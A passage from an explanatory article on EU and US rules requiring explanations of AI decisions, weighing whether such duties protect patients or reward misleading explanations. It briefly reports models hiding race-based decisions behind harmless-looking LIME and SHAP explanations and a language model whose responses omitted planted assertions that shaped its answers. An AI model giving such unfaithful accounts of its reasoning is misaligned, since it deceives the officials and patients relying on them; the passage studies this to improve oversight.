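| AI Act Article 13 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Information about the system and evidence of performance | No, but it could be included |
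| AI Act Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Effective human oversight | No, but it could help |
| AI Act Article 86 | Start date uncertain; Annex III systems only | An explanation of one decision, including the AI's role | No |

None of these rules requires developers to use a particular explanation method. A company that says the law required it to add heat maps is therefore exaggerating, although heat maps may help it meet a broader duty.

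### Protection or an incentive to mislead?

The best argument for a right to an explanation is that it lets people challenge decisions. Suppose software refuses a patient home care because her record wrongly states that she lives with her daughter. If the authority has to tell her that living alone would have changed the result, she can correct the record and ask for a new decision. A validation study wouldn't reveal the mistake in her record.

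Disclosure duties also help people who never see an individual explanation. A hospital can refuse to buy a tool whose developer won't say how it performed on patients like its own. Developers who know they must publish test results have a reason to run better tests.

The argument against requiring explanations is that officials can easily check whether an explanation exists and is readable, but need an experiment to check whether it is faithful. A developer can therefore comply most easily by producing a plausible explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a model could decide by race while its LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. Developers of language models could mislead officials without intending to, because a visible response can omit what influenced the answer. GPT-5.4's responses usually omitted planted assertions that had influenced its answers. In 2021, Ghassemi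 and colleagues warned regulators to be cautious about requiring explanations.

This objection applies much more strongly to the US exemption than to the European ruling. The exemption rewards developers for giving clinicians a basis to review, but no one checks beforehand that this basis reflects how the software works. In Europe, an explanation has to describe what the system actually applied, and a court can examine confidential details to check. But a patient has to bring a case first, and few who receive a convincing but false explanation will have any reason to.

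Officials could reduce the problem by asking questions they can check by running the model. For example, "Would this patient have qualified if she lived alone?" has a definite answer for a particular model and record, and an official with access to both can confirm it. If officials instead ask the developer to "explain the decision", the developer can choose the method, the baseline and the chart that makes the model look best.
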